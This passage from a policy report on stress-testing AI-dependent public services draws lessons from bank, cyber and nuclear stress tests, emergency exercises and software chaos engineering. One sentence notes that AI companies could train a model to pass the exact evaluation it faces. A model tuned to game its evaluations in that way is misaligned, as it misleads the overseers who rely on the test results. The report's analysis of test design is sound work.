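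A test triggered by a material change takes place only if someone notices the change and calls for the test. The agency may not know that its supplier has changed a safety filter, and a manager with a launch date to meet has an incentive to decide that a change isn't material. If the service stays the same, no test is triggered, even when staff are forgetting how to manage without it.

Continuous testing can catch changes that nobody announced. The benefits office could run 50 claims with known correct answers through its system every night. If an unannounced update makes the model wrong on one claim in a hundred, the first night has about a 40 percent chance of catching it, and a week of nights has a 97 percent chance. The weekly figure holds only if the office uses different claims each night. Some software companies go further and deliberately cause small faults in live systems, a practice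 called chaos engineering.

Nightly checks also raise false alarms. If the model has always got one claim in 200 wrong, at least one of the 50 will fail on about 22 percent of nights. The office could investigate only when two or more fail, which would happen by chance on fewer than 3 percent of nights, but it would take longer to notice a real change. Nightly checks also can't show whether 12 clerks can process claims by hand, or who decides to switch the model off.

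The FMA's list of DORA's requirements includes tests at least once a year for critical systems, further tests after larger changes, upgrades or incidents, and more testing where the risk is greater. This seems the right model for a public agency, with nightly checks added because an AI provider can make changes without the agency's knowledge. The agency would then run full exercises no more than a year apart, and a change could bring the next one forward but never delay it.

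It is harder to decide how much to repeat after each change. If the dispatch centre gets a new model that does the same job behind the same screens, it can run its 299 damaged calls and its other scripted faults on the replica, and leave the staff exercise until its usual date. If the new assistant also fills in the address automatically, call-takers will soon stop typing it and may no longer manage the earlier 45 calls an hour by hand, so the centre also needs a short drill. A 60-day notice is too short to plan a full operational exercise, for which Zacharis and colleagues allow at least 32 weeks, but it is long enough to switch off the assistant on the replica for an afternoon and count the calls again.

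## What bank stress tests show

Bank supervisors have tested the same large firms almost every year since the financial crisis, and some banks that passed needed rescuing within months. Comparing the results with what happened next shows which tests gave useful warnings and which were falsely reassuring. People who test AI services face some of the same temptations as those who test banks, such as keeping a scenario they know the service can survive.

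### How a supervisor's test works

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes a scenario for a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, finalised in February (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent. The Federal Reserve then uses its own models to estimate how much each of 32 large banks would lose and earn over two years.

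What matters at the end is the bank's *capital*, roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Losses use up capital first, so depositors are safe as long as some remains. Supervisors measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, with risky assets counting for more. Leaving out taxes and dividends, the calculation is:

K = (C + R − L) / A

C is the capital at the start, R is what the bank earns during the recession after running costs, L is what it loses and A is its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, earns $3 billion and loses $7 billion. It ends with $8 billion of capital, or 8 percent of those assets, which is above the basic American minimum of 4.5 percent.

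Because the bank's capital fell by four percentage points in the test, the Federal Reserve requires it to hold roughly 8.5 percent in normal times, four points more than the minimum. If it later falls below that level, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

In the 2026 test, the 32 banks together lost more than $708 billion on loans, but their capital fell by only 1.6 percentage points and all of them stayed above the minimum (Federal Reserve, 2026). Unusually, no bank's capital requirement changed, because the Federal Reserve had frozen the requirements until 2027 while it revised its models.

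### Why the 2009 test worked

The yearly tests grew out of an emergency test in 2009. That February, when investors couldn't tell which large American banks were solvent, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner announced a test of the 19 largest. The results, published in May, showed that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the severe scenario, and that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Those ten had six months to raise it, and all but GMAC, which specialised in car loans, did so without more public money.

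The test had a good reputation almost from the start. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, consider it critical to that success that a bank could get the capital it needed from the Treasury if it couldn't raise it from investors. Officials could therefore publish bad news about a bank without pushing it into collapse. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, credits the test only in combination with other crisis measures, and there is no way to know how well it would have worked without them.

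The severity of the scenario can't explain the success, because unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, higher than the 8.9 percent in the scenario.

### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010, European supervisors tried to repeat the American success. They tested 91 banks and failed seven, which together needed €3.5 billion more capital. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses.

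The 2011 test was stricter, but Dexia, a French and Belgian bank, passed it in July. By October, governments were breaking Dexia up to save what they could.

Both tests left out something important. In 2010, supervisors counted losses on government bonds that banks meant to trade but not on those they meant to keep, just as investors began to doubt that some governments would repay. Dexia's immediate problem was a shortage of cash, because lenders stopped renewing the short-term loans it depended on. A test that measured only capital couldn't detect this, just as a test of how many calls dispatchers can handle won't show that the phone line is about to fail.

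Ireland also provides a rough check on the argument about public money. By March 2011, the European Union and the International Monetary Fund had promised Ireland a rescue loan that included up to €35 billion for its banks. The Irish central bank then ran a new test of four lenders and found that they needed €24 billion, almost seven times the shortfall that the 2010 test had found in the whole of Europe. Supervisors have much less reason to avoid finding a shortfall when there is money to cover it, though this doesn't explain all of the difference, because Ireland's economy had also worsened in the meantime.

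### A model that nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans in mid-2008. Their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade designing a stress test for them, which took effect in 2002. In a paper Fannie Mae published that year, three prominent economists wrote that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies met the standard in all 24 quarters, usually by a wide margin. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

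Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted.

In the older data, borrowers who had borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

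Frame and colleagues tested how much this mattered by refitting the same model every quarter with the data available at the time. They then added information that OFHEO had left out, such as credit scores and local unemployment. The legal minimum capital for these guarantees was 0.45 percent of the loans.

| Model | First quarter in which estimated losses exceeded the minimum | Estimated losses at the takeover |
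|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Refitted, with more information | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.70% |

The original model produced a warning only in the same quarter as the takeover. Refitting the model would alone have produced it nine months earlier.

The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11 percent from peak to trough in the test and by 18 percent in reality. Worse, prices in the test rose slightly for the first two and a half years, although borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. With the real fall in prices and the fullest model, the test would have shown a capital shortage in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. Frame and colleagues do not condemn a test merely because reality turned out worse, since a scenario extreme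 enough to prevent every failure might cost more than it saved.

The test would still have had a less obvious flaw. It assumed "no new business", so it covered only loans the companies already had, but more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the improved test implied that, two years earlier, the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital at all, which isn't believable.

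The dispatch centre would make the same assumption, that nothing will change, if it tested its assistant only on last year's recorded calls. Suppose a care home for 200 people with dementia opens in March. Its calls won't resemble the recordings, so the planners should write some themselves. This involves guessing about the future, which a government watchdog objected to in OFHEO's test in 2002, but so does relying only on the recordings.

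OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required a test that anyone with the right data could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and had to seek formal public comment on each important change. It also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Because the companies knew exactly how the test worked, they could take on risks that it measured badly.

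An earlier warning might also have led to a bad outcome. To raise so much capital quickly, the companies might have had to reduce their support for lending, which could have deepened the housing slump.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without having taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. Its assets had tripled in two years to more than $200 billion, but according to the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, the rules for growing banks would have delayed its first test until 2024. An agency could create a similar gap by exempting small pilot projects from testing. If a chatbot grows from 50 users to 50,000 in a year, the agency needs to test it as it grows, without waiting for a grace period to end.

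Taking the Federal Reserve's stress test earlier might not have helped Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors then withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The 2022 test scenario, however, kept short-term rates near zero. The main scenario in 2026 still had rates falling, so a bank with the same weakness could look fairly safe in it.

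The review's most useful finding for an agency is that managers switched to less cautious assumptions when the bank's own tests showed it might run short of cash. They also changed a model of interest-rate risk by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which lowered the measured risk without making the bank safer. A dispatch centre would be doing the same if it failed a drill at 45 calls an hour and then changed the planning figure to 55 without training anyone.

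### Can banks learn the test?

In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the 2013 and 2014 tests and found that the projected losses of banks that took both were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could therefore have made a good guess at its 2014 result from its 2013 result.

Sound tests could produce this correlation, because a bank's loans change slowly and a weakness that lasts two years should appear in both tests. But supervisors still learned little new from the second test, and it gave banks a stable target to prepare for.

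There is some evidence that banks adjust their behaviour to improve their test results. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found in a 2020 study that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter that supplied the test's starting figures, then let them fall again. An agency could similarly improve its result for a short time by putting its best call-takers on duty for the exercise. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that tested banks cut back their lending, especially to riskier borrowers. This did reduce the banks' risk, but it made loans harder to get. A benefits office might likewise pass its test by sending every doubtful claim to a caseworker, which would protect the office from wrong decisions but leave more claimants waiting three weeks.

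Adjusting to a test can be useful. If dispatchers practise working on paper because they expect an outage drill, the drill has already done some good. The practice is a problem only if it doesn't help them handle other faults.

An agency can measure how much its staff's performance depends on knowing which fault to expect. Suppose the dispatch centre warns one shift that the ambulance map will freeze and another that some addresses will be missing, then gives both shifts both faults on a replica of the system. If staff handle 57 of 60 calls correctly under the fault they expected and 42 of 60 under the other, much of their skill is limited to the fault they were warned about. The shifts get different warnings because one fault may be harder than the other, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the warning.

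### Publishing the models

American banks have long complained about the opposite problem, that they couldn't predict the test. Plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit blamed the Federal Reserve's opaque models for volatile results (Hintze, 2026). According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Federal Reserve proposed in October 2025 to publish its models for public comment and to take comments on each year's scenarios before making them final. It had already proposed averaging each bank's results over two years.

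The Federal Reserve's board adopted both changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The board expects them to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half with little effect on the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*). The dissenter, Michael Barr, who had led the Silicon Valley Bank review, thought the new rules would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility.

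Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that opening the models to public comment will help to correct their faults. Outsiders did find the faults in OFHEO's model once they could examine it, although this was seven years after the collapse. The argument for secrecy is that firms that know the test will tailor their behavior to pass it. The forum essay *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* applies this argument to AI companies, which could train a model to pass the exact evaluation it will face.

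OFHEO's history gives Barr's worry some support, but the comparison is imperfect. OFHEO published its model and then did not change it, whereas the Federal Reserve can write a new scenario every year and will invite comments on any important change to its models. The first test to use models revised after public comment will be in 2027, so nobody knows yet how banks will respond.

An agency could publish the kinds of fault, the tolerance and the scoring method in advance, so that critics can object to them, but keep the particular fault and its timing secret until the exercise is over.

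The averaging rule would be a bad one for public services to copy. It makes sense for a bank, which can't easily raise capital one year and return it the next. But if the longest wait at the dispatch centre is eight minutes in one test and two minutes in the next, the average meets the centre's five-minute limit even though the first test exceeded it. Another new rule suits a public service much better. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will count whichever causes the greater loss.

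### The cyber stress tests

The bank stress tests most relevant to AI services cover disruption to computer systems rather than recessions. In its 2022 test, the Bank of England used a scenario in which an attack corrupted the data behind retail payments. The tolerance for disruption was that payments should still go through by the end of the day they were due. Participation was voluntary, and the Bank used the exercise to learn about the system rather than to pass or fail participants.

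The findings the Bank published in March 2023 showed that restarting quickly can conflict with keeping records accurate. Before restarting, a firm has to find out which records it can trust, and this may take longer than a day. Missing the deadline can be safer than restarting with corrupted records, which may spread errors to other firms. The benefits office could face the same decision after someone tampers with its payment file, so its exercise should make a named person choose between paying late and paying from records that may be wrong.

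The European Central Bank's 2024 stress test assumed that every defence had failed and an attacker had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Some banks had to carry out a real recovery. The ECB reported in July 2024 that banks generally had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them, for instance in how they protected backups and assessed their dependence on outside technology suppliers. It published no scores for individual banks.

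The supervisor did not add a capital requirement based on the results, but used them in its wider yearly assessment of each bank. Capital can pay for some of the damage from a cyberattack but can't restore a database.

Both tests asked firms how they would cope, so they did not measure how firms affect one another. *Cyber resilience stress testing from a macroprudential perspective* (Vermeulen, Sydow and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining such "bottom-up" answers with "top-down" models, in which the authority calculates how trouble at one firm would spread to the rest.

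### The call for AI-specific tests

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee found that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA ran AI-specific stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee accused them of a "wait and see" approach and urged them to begin such tests so that firms could prepare for market shocks caused by automated systems (Insurance Journal, 2026).

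In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the accusation but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for understanding AI's risks. The Bank was studying how AI might affect the economy and markets so that its existing tests would cover a wide enough range of outcomes, but she didn't promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank was also adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. A taskforce of authorities and firms had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools.

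The phrase "AI stress test" covers very different events here, such as a crash in the share prices of AI companies or an outage at an AI supplier. The Bank was also using simulations to study *herding*, in which many AI trading agents react in the same way and make a fall in prices worse. For example, if one agent sells when a price drops by 5 percent, the sale may push the price down far enough that the next agent sells too.

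Something similar to herding can happen in public services, even though agencies don't trade. If 30 counties use the same model to rank emergency calls, an update that makes the model misread one description of a stroke will affect all 30 on the same day. Each county may see only one or two such calls a month and treat them as isolated mistakes. A shared set of test calls would reveal the pattern much sooner.

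The committee also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would put their services to financial firms under direct oversight. When Breeden replied on 1 April, the regime was more than a year old and the government had not designated any companies.

### What carries over to public services

The lesson of 2009 carries over most directly. An agency should set aside money and staff for repairs before it runs a test, because managers who know they can't afford to fix anything will be tempted to choose an easy scenario. Van Loo (2022), in *Stress Testing Governance*, looks at stress tests in several fields, including banking, and concludes that they have too often failed to improve readiness significantly.

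OFHEO's experience suggests a second habit, which takes little effort. Each year, before writing new scenarios, the agency can compare last year's predictions with what happened. If it predicted that staff could handle 45 calls an hour by hand and they managed 38 during a real outage in May, it has to change the planning figure even if the centre passed its last test.

What doesn't carry over is the single number at the end. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss whether the loss came from mortgages, credit cards or fraud, so a supervisor can add up everything that goes wrong and compare the total with one buffer. An agency's reserves protect against some faults and not others. For the dispatch centre, they might look like this:

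| Reserve | The assistant stops | The assistant ranks calls wrongly | The phones fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call-takers | Helps at once | Helps only after someone notices | No help |
| A second AI provider | Helps, unless both use the same cloud company | Helps if staff compare the two rankings | No help |
| Paper cards and regular practice | Helps | Helps only after someone notices | No help |
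| An agreement with a neighbouring centre | Helps, unless it uses the same assistant | Helps only after someone notices | Helps if the phone company can divert the calls |

Ten extra call-takers don't make up for having no way to divert calls. The centre therefore needs a separate result for each kind of fault, and a good result for one shouldn't offset a bad result for another. These reserves are also harder to measure than capital. A bank can calculate its capital from its accounts every quarter, but the centre finds out how well its paper cards work only when staff try to use them. The centre's reserves also can't compensate a patient who died waiting, whereas a bank's capital can cover a financial loss.

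An authority that tests many organisations against the same scenario can discover that they share a fallback as well as a supplier. Suppose every county in a region names the same regional centre as its fallback, and the centre can take 40 extra calls an hour. A county that loses its assistant has 15 more calls an hour than it can handle. The centre can cover two counties, but three would send it 45 calls an hour. Every county could therefore pass its own test, even though the plan would fail if three lost their assistants at the same time.

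## What drills and live tests in nuclear power, emergency planning and software show

Nuclear operators, emergency planners and software companies have tested their fallbacks for decades, either by having staff act out an emergency or by deliberately breaking working equipment. Their record is mixed. Some tests exposed weaknesses that nobody repaired before a disaster, and one led to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the worst in the history of nuclear power.

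### The European tests after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Two weeks later, European Union leaders asked for stress tests of every nuclear plant in the Union. The tests covered more than 140 reactors and were the first multinational exercise on this scale, according to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012).

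The tests were desk studies in which each operator worked out how its plant would cope with an extreme earthquake or flood, and how long the fuel would stay safe without power or cooling. According to NucNet's *final stress test report highlights four main areas for improvement*, operators submitted their assessments by 31 October 2011, national regulators reviewed them by the end of the year, and foreign reviewers then examined the regulators' reports. A team of eight also spent several days in each of the 17 countries that took part.

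Foreign reviewers are less likely to share an operator's blind spots, but several days is a short time. France had 58 reactors, so eight people working five eight-hour days would have had about five and a half person-hours for each. When the review ended in April 2012, the EU's energy commissioner announced additional plant visits, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*.

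The EU stress tests of nuclear plants had no pass mark. *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants* (Wenisch and Becker, 2012), a study for Greenpeace, criticised this and also objected that the people who carried out and checked the tests weren't impartial. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but the first criticism is reasonable, because without a set limit, such as a dispatch centre's five-minute limit, a plant can't fail the test and can only receive a list of improvements.

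A list of improvements is still valuable if someone acts on it, but the follow-up was slow. In October 2012 the European Commission reported that some countries had not finished safety measures agreed after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, so experts had already known for more than 25 years about some of the problems the tests found.

### Mock attacks on American plants

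American nuclear plants also undergo *force-on-force* exercises, in which the plant's guards try to stop mock attackers from reaching equipment whose loss could damage the reactor. Failure is easier to define than in the European tests, because the guards either protect the equipment or don't.

They usually succeed. They failed in one of 23 exercises in 2014, according to the trade magazine POWER. Of the 35 exercises in 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted 33 as effective, one as ineffective and one as having no clear result.

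These numbers are too small to show whether security improved between the two years. Even if all the exercises were independent, one failure in 23 would rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent. The 35 exercises of 2023 took place in 18 inspections, so many of them probably tested the same plant and some of the same guards as another exercise.

A high pass rate can also mean that the attackers were too weak or too predictable. The plants know roughly when an exercise is coming, and the rules limit what the attackers can do. According to an often-quoted figure, nearly half of the tests in an earlier programme in the 1990s revealed significant weaknesses. Plants have since strengthened their security, but the tests changed too, so the two pass rates aren't comparable. For the same reason, an agency should record the red team's hours, prior knowledge, tools and number of attempts in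 each cyberattack test.

The NRC reports the results to Congress each year in classified and unclassified versions. An agency could likewise publish how many exercises it passed without telling attackers which ones it failed.

### The test at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing a safety feature. If the plant lost its outside power, the emergency diesel generators would take time to start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could power the pumps until then as it slowed down. In a test the year before, the power had fallen too quickly, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, so staff repeated the test with new voltage regulators.

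The planners thought of it as a test of electrical equipment. They didn't coordinate properly with the people responsible for the reactor's safety, planned inadequate precautions, and didn't warn the operators of the danger.

The test plan called for the reactor to run at 700 megawatts or more, but its power had dropped, and the operators could bring it back to only about 200. They went ahead with the test anyway. By then, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down would have taken about 20 seconds, according to the OECD NEA's *Chernobyl*. Staff had also bypassed an automatic shutdown that low steam pressure would have triggered. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

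Sources disagree about how much the test was to blame for the Chernobyl accident. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that staff had carried out all the necessary safety measures, although the safety section of the test programme looked blank. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which revised an earlier international report, put more emphasis on faults in the reactor's design, such as control rods that could briefly increase the power as they went in. Both explanations can be true, because the test put the reactor in a state where its design faults were most dangerous.

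A dispatch centre could make a similar mistake on a much smaller scale. Its building manager might treat a night-time generator test as maintenance and not tell the dispatchers. Everyone whose work a test could disrupt should therefore see the plan and be able to object. The centre also needs conditions for starting a test, not just for stopping one. If it planned a live test for 30 calls an hour and 43 are coming in, it should postpone the test, even if staff have stayed late for it. Nobody should switch off an automatic safeguard just to let a test finish.

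### Hurricane Pam

When the new head of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) visited New Orleans in 2001, he was surprised to find no federal plan for a catastrophic hurricane there. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, adds that FEMA had not responded to an earlier request for money. A planning exercise finally began in July 2004, 13 months before Katrina struck, as a series of workshops about a fictional hurricane called Pam.

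By then, delays and cuts had weakened the exercise. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, said the original plan was to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, the banks that protect the city from flooding. After FEMA reduced the funding, the planners left out the evacuation and chose a less severe storm. A follow-up session was delayed until July 2005, too late to produce further planning documents before Katrina, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). In the real storm, the levees broke while tens of thousands of people were still in the city.

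The Senate report *Hurricane Katrina* found that the Hurricane Pam exercise and others had given federal, state and local officials warning of what such a hurricane could do. According to the report, Louisiana should have given more thought to filling the gaps in federal funding itself.

State and local officials replied that they had used ideas from the exercise and that these had reduced the harm. This is plausible, since even a half-written plan can save time, and people who have met before usually work together better. However, the officials were partly defending their own work, and nobody can observe how they would have handled Katrina without Pam. A fairer check would compare the response on the tasks Pam covered with the response on those the cuts removed. If the covered tasks went better, the exercise probably helped, unless the planners had kept the easier ones.

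An agency can make the same comparison after any real outage by listing what staff did well and badly, then checking which of those things they had practised. If partial preparation did help in New Orleans, then a small exercise can be better than none, but that doesn't justify leaving out the evacuation.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. According to Peters in *Lloyd*, an article in a local government magazine, the final report found that the country's preparedness and response were "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. Peters also reports testimony to the official COVID-19 inquiry that the lessons were kept secret from councils, which would have had to carry out much of the response.

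The inquiry heard that by June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken up some of the staff who might have done the rest.

Completing all 22 would still have left a gap, because Cygnus started seven weeks into an imaginary flu pandemic, when the disease had already spread widely. Participants practised coping with mass illness but not preventing it. Critics have since faulted the government for basing its early response to COVID-19 on a plan for flu, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. A benefits office could make a similar mistake if every outage exercise began after managers had switched to paper, because staff would never practise noticing the fault or deciding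 what to do about it.

There is better evidence here than in New Orleans that partial preparation helped. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, and the government based the Coronavirus Act on that draft. Parliament passed the Act within a week in March 2020. This is stronger evidence than a participant's opinion because anyone can compare the draft with the Act, but it doesn't show how many people the preparation protected.

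*Module 1*, the inquiry's first report (Hallett, 2024), recommended a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It said governments should publish their findings within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. It also recommended putting all exercise reports and emergency plans in a single online archive that everyone involved in emergency planning can use, so councils would no longer depend on a ministry to share what it had learned.

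### Breaking live software on purpose

Software companies can test much more often than a government can rehearse a pandemic, but Google also runs one large annual exercise, called Disaster Recovery Testing. Its engineers founded the programme in 2006 to deliberately cause failures in important systems and business processes, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the exercise as a company-wide event that lasts several days.

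SFU's *Game Days* (2014), lecture notes based on that article, records that the tests have caused real outages and lost the company revenue, but that teams are on site and ready to fix problems quickly. The notes also explain why the company needs a large exercise as well as frequent small ones. When a network fault cuts a data centre in two, several services must switch to backups, including the one computers use to find each other and the one that holds the account directory. Each may pass its own weekly test, but the recovery can still fail if one needs the other to start.

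Netflix tests more often and usually on a smaller scale. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company turned this practice into a method of experimenting on live systems. Engineers start with a measure of normal service, called the *steady state*, and predict that it will hold despite a particular fault. For example, people should still be able to watch videos if Netflix loses its bookmarks, which record where each viewer stopped.

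The table shows the steps of this experiment, with figures from *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019). The last column applies the same steps to a hypothetical public chatbot that serves 20,000 people a day.

| Step | Netflix | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a measure of normal service | Videos started each second | People who get an answer without giving up |
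| State a hypothesis | Viewers can start videos without bookmarks | People get a useful reply when document search fails |
| Pick two random groups | 1 percent of users in each | 200 people in each |
| Cause the fault for one group | Requests for bookmarks return an error | Document search returns an error |
| Stop early if necessary | Software ends the test if too many viewers have trouble | Software ends the test if more than 50 people give up |
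| Compare the groups | A difference reveals a weakness | A difference reveals a weakness |

The second group lets engineers separate the effect of the fault from ordinary changes, such as a busy evening. Each group has its own small set of servers, two out of 180 in Netflix's example. The automatic stop needs current data, but Netflix's main monitoring system was typically five minutes behind, so the engineers added a separate count of successful and failed video starts that updated every second.

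Netflix also limits the risk by running experiments only on weekdays from nine to five, when engineers are at work, and by letting all of them together affect no more than 5 percent of the traffic in any region. Once a month, the company rehearses the loss of a whole Amazon data region. It can't switch off Amazon's computers, so it redirects that region's users to other regions as if the computers had failed.

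The experiments have exposed programs that waited too long for a reply and supposedly optional services that were more important to the business than their owners thought. But passing an experiment doesn't show that a system can handle every form of the same failure. One service passed an experiment in which Netflix made it return errors. Later, in a real incident, all of its servers were missing from the list that other programs use to find them, which the experiment hadn't simulated.

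Failures that affect only a small group of users are also hard to see in overall totals. If videos fail on one unusual brand of television, the total number of video starts barely changes. A public chatbot could likewise fail people who write in Somali without much change in its overall results, so the agency should check their results separately.

The method needs a lot of traffic. If 20 of the 200 people in the chatbot's normal group give up and 40 in the fault group give up, the fault is very probably responsible. If only 24 in the fault group give up, the difference could easily be chance. At the dispatch centre, 1 percent of traffic would be one call every 100 minutes, so an experiment would take weeks and might still lead to a death. Live faults of this kind suit services with many users and little at stake in each request.

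### Does chaos engineering reduce outages?

Neither Netflix paper reports how often the service failed before and after the experiments began. The 2019 paper says only that the experiments found vulnerabilities that could have led to outages. Fixing these vulnerabilities has presumably prevented some outages, but the papers don't show how many.

Reviews of the wider literature don't fill this gap. In *Chaos Engineering*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) examined 96 sources and found that the academic ones mostly proposed new tools or techniques, typically without testing them fully. They call for more empirical research on how organisations adopt the method and manage its costs. They also list neglecting safety mechanisms as a common bad practice, citing 27 of the sources.

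There are many industry accounts of chaos engineering, but they often come from companies with a commercial interest in it. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 practitioner sources, 32 of them from vendors' websites. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025) cites a 2021 survey report by Gremlin, which sells chaos engineering tools, as evidence of how widely companies use the method. Gremlin also reported that teams that ran experiments often had very high availability. But well-run teams may be more likely both to run experiments and to have reliable systems, so the survey can't show that the experiments improved availability.

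Better evidence would be hard to collect because serious outages are rare. An agency that averages four a year might start running experiments and have only two the next year. Even if the experiments made no difference, it would have two or fewer in about one year in four. If the rate stayed at half for three years, the agency would have six outages instead of the expected 12, and a total that low would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. But over three years the agency would also have changed its software, staff and suppliers, any of which could explain the drop.

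The agency can find out sooner whether a repair worked by causing the same fault again. If 40 of 200 people gave up when the document search failed in March, and 21 of 200 did in May, the repair probably worked. This is weaker evidence than a drop in real outages, because the next real outage may have a different cause.

### What reviews of health exercises measure

Emergency planners in health services have studied exercises more systematically, but they too have seldom measured performance in a real emergency. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review of courses and exercises, includes many studies that measured participants' satisfaction or their ratings of their own skills, and some that also tested their knowledge. In one American study, the average knowledge score of 817 people rose from 72 to 94, but the review found no data on their skills.

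In another study, 120 people rated their own skills at an average of 2.2 out of 5 before the training and 4.0 afterwards. Only 59 of them answered a later follow-up, where the average was 4.3. This suggests that the gain lasted, but if the other 61 had fallen back to 2.2, the average for all 120 would have been about 3.2.

Participants' opinions are easy to collect and usually favourable. After tabletop exercises described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85 percent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may well be right, but they gave this opinion before facing such an emergency. A more recent review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), looks for practices that can make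 exercises better. This is useful to planners but doesn't settle whether exercises improve a real response.

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* studies health staff who responded to a real terrorist attack in Britain. Its authors believe it is the first to collect systematic data on how exercises directly affected staff's response to such an incident in the UK. They conclude that the evidence supports regular exercises, especially ones in which staff carry out the response instead of only discussing it. But the study relies on staff's own views, including 21 interviews, and people who coped well may give an earlier exercise too much credit.

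To measure performance more directly, a dispatch centre could choose half of its call-takers at random to practise in March and let the others practise in June. In May, it would run the same unannounced outage on the replica for both groups and count the calls they handle correctly. The difference would show how much the March practice still helped two months later. If the centre also asked the call-takers beforehand how well they expected to do, it would learn whether the confident ones perform better.

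### When such tests appear to work

The available cases are a biased sample. Investigators examined Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus closely because disasters followed, but an exercise that leads to repairs and prevents a disaster rarely gets an inquiry. This probably makes emergency exercises look less useful than they are. Accounts from software companies have the opposite bias, because a company that gives up on such tests has little reason to publish anything about them.

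Even so, the evidence supports one condition, that someone must repair the weaknesses an exercise finds. Pam and Cygnus both revealed weaknesses and left officials enough time to fix at least some of them. An agency should therefore count the repairs it has finished as well as the exercises it has held.

When money is short, planners should keep the hardest part of an exercise and cut elsewhere. A benefits office with money for only one afternoon would probably learn more by practising the restart of a corrupted payment system with six people than by discussing a mild outage with sixty. It should judge the result by what happens to the public, such as how many people get the right payment on time. Netflix similarly measures how many videos people start, because a server can fail without any viewer noticing.

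Netflix can test on live users because it can end an experiment automatically and send the affected viewers back to normal servers. A dispatch centre can't undo a caller's ten-minute wait, so it should test most faults on a replica of its system. Small, frequent tests don't replace a large one, because only a large test shows whether several backups work together.

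## Who must test, who checks, and what a failure leads to

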